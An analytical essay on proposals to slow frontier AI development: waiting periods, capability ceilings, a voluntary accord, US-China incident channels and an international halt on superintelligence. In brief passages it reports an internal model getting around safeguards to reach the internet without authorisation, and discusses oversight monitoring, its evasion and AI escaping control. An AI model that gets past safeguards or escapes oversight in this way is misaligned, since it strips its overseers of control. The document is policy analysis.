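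The speed limit is the most specific of these proposals. After a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wanted the rule to draw a line somewhere between ordinary uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, and the closed loop.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the proposed legal wait as an experiment. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei concedes that this is much shorter than the legal wait would be. He argues that it still prevents a new model from immediately starting to improve the next one, and gives people time to study the new model first.

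The company also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

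### How much time a wait buys

The effect of a wait depends mostly on what the company does while waiting. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, and the first successor takes 180 days to build. The next four take 90, 45, 22.5 and 11.25 days, so the fifth successor arrives after 349 days. Suppose instead that the company has to wait after finishing each of the first four successors.

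During a wait, the company would presumably continue its research with its best permitted model. If that model works half as fast as the new one, a 14-day wait delays research by seven days. If all research stopped, the delay would equal the full wait.

| Length of each wait | Days to the fifth successor if research stops | Days to the fifth successor if research continues with older models |
|---|---|---|
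| No wait | 349 | 349 |
| 14 days | 405 | 377 |
| 60 days | 589 | 450 |
| 90 days | 709 | 495 |

The 60-day wait is more than four times as long as the 14-day one, but in the last column it delays the fifth successor only about 3.6 times as much. By the fourth successor, the older model finishes the job before the wait is over. (Real training runs would probably not shrink to 11 days so smoothly, so only the pattern is meant seriously.)

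Even a short wait sets a minimum time for each cycle of improvement. By Ord's argument, this minimum rules out growth that becomes infinite at a fixed date, though growth could still be very fast.

More detailed forecasts give similar results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They give the same explanation, that research continues with a model only slightly behind the new one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, the estimated delays are about two and four weeks, respectively.

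The two forecasts aren't independent, since both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of three or more for the 60-day wait to gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Lifland's figures also assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027. If the law covered only models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could avoid the wait by making many improvements that were each too small to qualify.

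The pretraining delay gains even less time, a median of two to three days in Lifland's model, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The gain is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can start with better methods. The delay is easier to defend as time for repairs, because eighteen thousand fixes may well make the company safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time.

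### What happens if rivals don't wait

If a rival in the example starts level with the waiting company and never waits, a company with the 14-day wait reaches its fifth successor only 28 days after the rival. But generations are so short by then that when the rival finishes its fifth successor, the waiting company has only its third. With a 60-day wait, it has only its second. A company that began a month ahead would lose its whole lead during the first 60-day wait.

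This probably helps explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and wants 60 to 90 for everyone. The Straits Times took the difference as a sign of competitive pressure on the company. When only one company waits, people still get time to examine its model, but the world's most capable AI could still be working on its own successor somewhere else.

Olle Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever its rivals do. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 after the second essay. He calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations, six waits of 14 days would delay the end by 84 days.

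His 84 days are, if anything, generous, because he assumes that nothing happens during the waits. It is harder to say whether it would help for one company to stop alone. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be at the frontier, so the direct delay might be small. The case for stopping rests more on the shock to governments and the public, and nobody has good evidence on how large that shock would be.

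Lifland recommends something between the two positions. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China kept racing, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. He objects that Amodei writes as if domestic measures could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

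A waiting period is also easy to break in secret. Outsiders can't see when a company finishes training a model, so they don't know when the wait begins. Nor can they see whether a researcher has asked the new model for an idea, or whether an experiment labelled as safety research is about capabilities. Embedded evaluators could check the logs of which model did which work, if they had full access and enough staff. In the example, a company that cheated on a 60-day rule would gain up to 30 days per generation over honest rivals, when a month mattered most.

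### Competition law, and the other companies' answers

Three companies that want to slow down can't simply agree to do so. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to improve their products more slowly could look like that, even if the motive was safety. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Anthropic had already asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation they would permit. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI first and to help it instead, and keeping that promise might raise the same legal question.

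A company that waits on its own doesn't risk breaking competition law, and neither do companies that all wait because a law requires it. Sharing safety findings is probably less risky than agreeing on dates. In Gan's race model, laboratories that decide together accept delays that none would accept alone. An agreement on dates would therefore help most, but it is also the hardest for the companies to make themselves. Competition law may leave a government as the only body that can make the decision for them.

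Two rival chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably to the September essay. Altman told the United Nations Security Council later that month that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

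Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman want the companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up.

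As Reece notes, Amodei is more worried about how fast AI advances, and OpenAI's leaders about how much smarter than people it becomes. A speed limit can leave the order of the companies unchanged, but under a ceiling on capability the leader stops and the followers catch up, so more companies could soon break the agreement by going a little further. Any company that did so would gain a lead over all those that had stopped.

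A ceiling on capability also needs a measure that all the companies accept. OpenAI publishes the perplexity of its models and would like Anthropic to do the same. But a company could stay within a perplexity limit while using reinforcement learning to make its AI much better at research.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as an example of a technology leader who did not side with Amodei and Altman. However, Meta and Google both signed a weaker commitment at the White House.

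### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

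The companies promised four layers of control over frontier models. They would monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure it did not hack other systems. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, and an independent auditor would check it again. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and see that the company fixed the problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

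The accord has no legal force, though its text allows for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

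None of the four layers limits speed, so a company could keep every promise and still race as fast as it liked. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Amazon. Since the auditors report to a company's own board, its rivals might never learn that it had broken its promises. A company that broke them would save the cost of the audits and avoid some delay, and would risk little more than embarrassment if the public found out.

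The accord is still useful for later agreements, because auditors who already know how a company trains its models could check a waiting period much sooner than auditors starting from nothing. The accord also gives the companies a government-approved reason to meet, although it presumably doesn't protect them if they use the meetings to agree on a slower pace.

### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) opposes leaving any of these measures to the companies. He would rather have the government enforce its rules more aggressively and make companies pay for the harm they cause. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first, since he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. In Karpf's view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and Amodei can revise them when they get in its way.

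Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the company's employees earn will eventually apply for a job at the company. If the company's funders pay evaluators as much as its engineers, that funding also makes their independence doubtful. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

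METR's study of Anthropic provides some evidence on both sides, because METR published its own estimate of the speed-up but had to accept Anthropic's redactions.

Amodei's second essay answers part of the criticism by calling for mandatory testing and for government power to block both releases and internal training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that federal law should set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. These positions don't obviously favour Anthropic, which would be as exposed to lawsuits as other companies.

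Amodei says good practices spread through a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic thereby draws others into both the race to the top and the race to build more capable AI, and that its idea of the top is still woefully inadequate. A 14-day wait could spread between companies this way because each gives up little by adopting it, but a 90-day wait probably couldn't.

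### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A law that bound every American company would still leave out China. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei thinks, governance can't be limited to one coalition, and recommends a United Nations process on verification. Amodei himself wants both talks with China and strict export controls on chips. It is hard to persuade China to accept both, since looser chip controls were among Xi Jinping's main requests in September.

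The two governments held their first dialogue on AI that month, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Before his summit with Xi, Trump wrote publicly that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Xi said at the White House that AI development must always remain under human control.

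The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But both governments then confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a further dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American statement about "SI incidents" and a Chinese one about "AI incidents".

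In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices in the next stage of the talks for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). These exchanges are the closest the talks come to joint guardrails, and they include no commitment to slow AI development. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026).

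The incident channel is the easiest of these measures to set up because it needs only two governments, but it depends on honest reporting. A government that hides an incident avoids embarrassment and doesn't reveal how advanced its AI is, and the other side may never find out. The American government also has to hear about the incident from a company first. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it is unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

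A warning could still be very important, because without one Beijing might mistake an accidental attack on Chinese networks by a swarm of American agents for sabotage. The Hugging Face attack shows how complicated such incidents can be. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models for defence but was blocked by their safeguards, so it fought off the American agents with an open Chinese model.

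IFP recommends building on the dialogue by having the two countries jointly write guidelines for managing very rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify an agreement before they need one. In July, China launched its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. The United States would therefore have to deal with rival proposals as well as rival companies.

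### A worldwide halt

Some researchers think that slowing down is not enough and that governments should stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what that would involve. The institute has long warned that misaligned AI could cause human extinction. The proposed halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades.

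By their estimate, a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. The agreement therefore eventually has to cover the whole world. The United States and China would lead it as the first members of an executive council, and would bring in other countries with security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions.

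The limits are stated in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps in training. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover new models at a scale developers had already passed by 2025. People could keep using existing AI.

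To enforce this, governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers, and would follow new chips from the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to these sites. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show whether someone was training a new model or running an existing one.

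Some arithmetic shows why the limit is so low. If an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A hidden site with 1,000 chips, worth roughly $30 million, would reach 10^24 in less than two weeks. If algorithms become ten times more efficient in a year, 16 chips can then do the same work in about ten weeks instead of two years.

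For this reason Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines the monitoring. Research is much harder to monitor than chips. People can think of a better algorithm without a data centre, and by late 2026 existing models could do a good part of the work. The halt is meant to take effect before AI can automate AI research. If it came later, inspectors would have to distinguish an AI serving customers from one designing its successor, although both may run on the same chips in the same building.

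A member that cheats has more to gain under a halt than under any of the milder measures, because everyone else has stopped. Its lead would grow until others noticed, though it would have few chips and few people to work with. If the other members found out, they would presumably resort to sanctions or sabotage. As in the moratorium game, governments would join only if they feared a catastrophe much more than losing to a rival.

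Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead, would hurt industry and financial markets, and could expose secrets to foreign inspectors. They also admit that it would create some openings for authoritarian control, though they think fewer than the present course does, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Losing the American lead is probably the most difficult of these drawbacks in practice, because the United States is one of the two countries that would have to start the agreement.

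Bostrom objects to analyses that count only the dangers of superintelligence, because a halt would also deprive people of its benefits. If AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, as Amodei believes, a halt of several decades would lead to a great many preventable deaths. Supporters of a halt can answer that extinction would kill more people, but then the right length depends on how quickly alignment research reduces the danger. The agreement would need some way to decide when the danger was low enough to end the halt. The council would at first include only the United States and China, and either might refuse to end the halt if it expected the other to win the race that followed.
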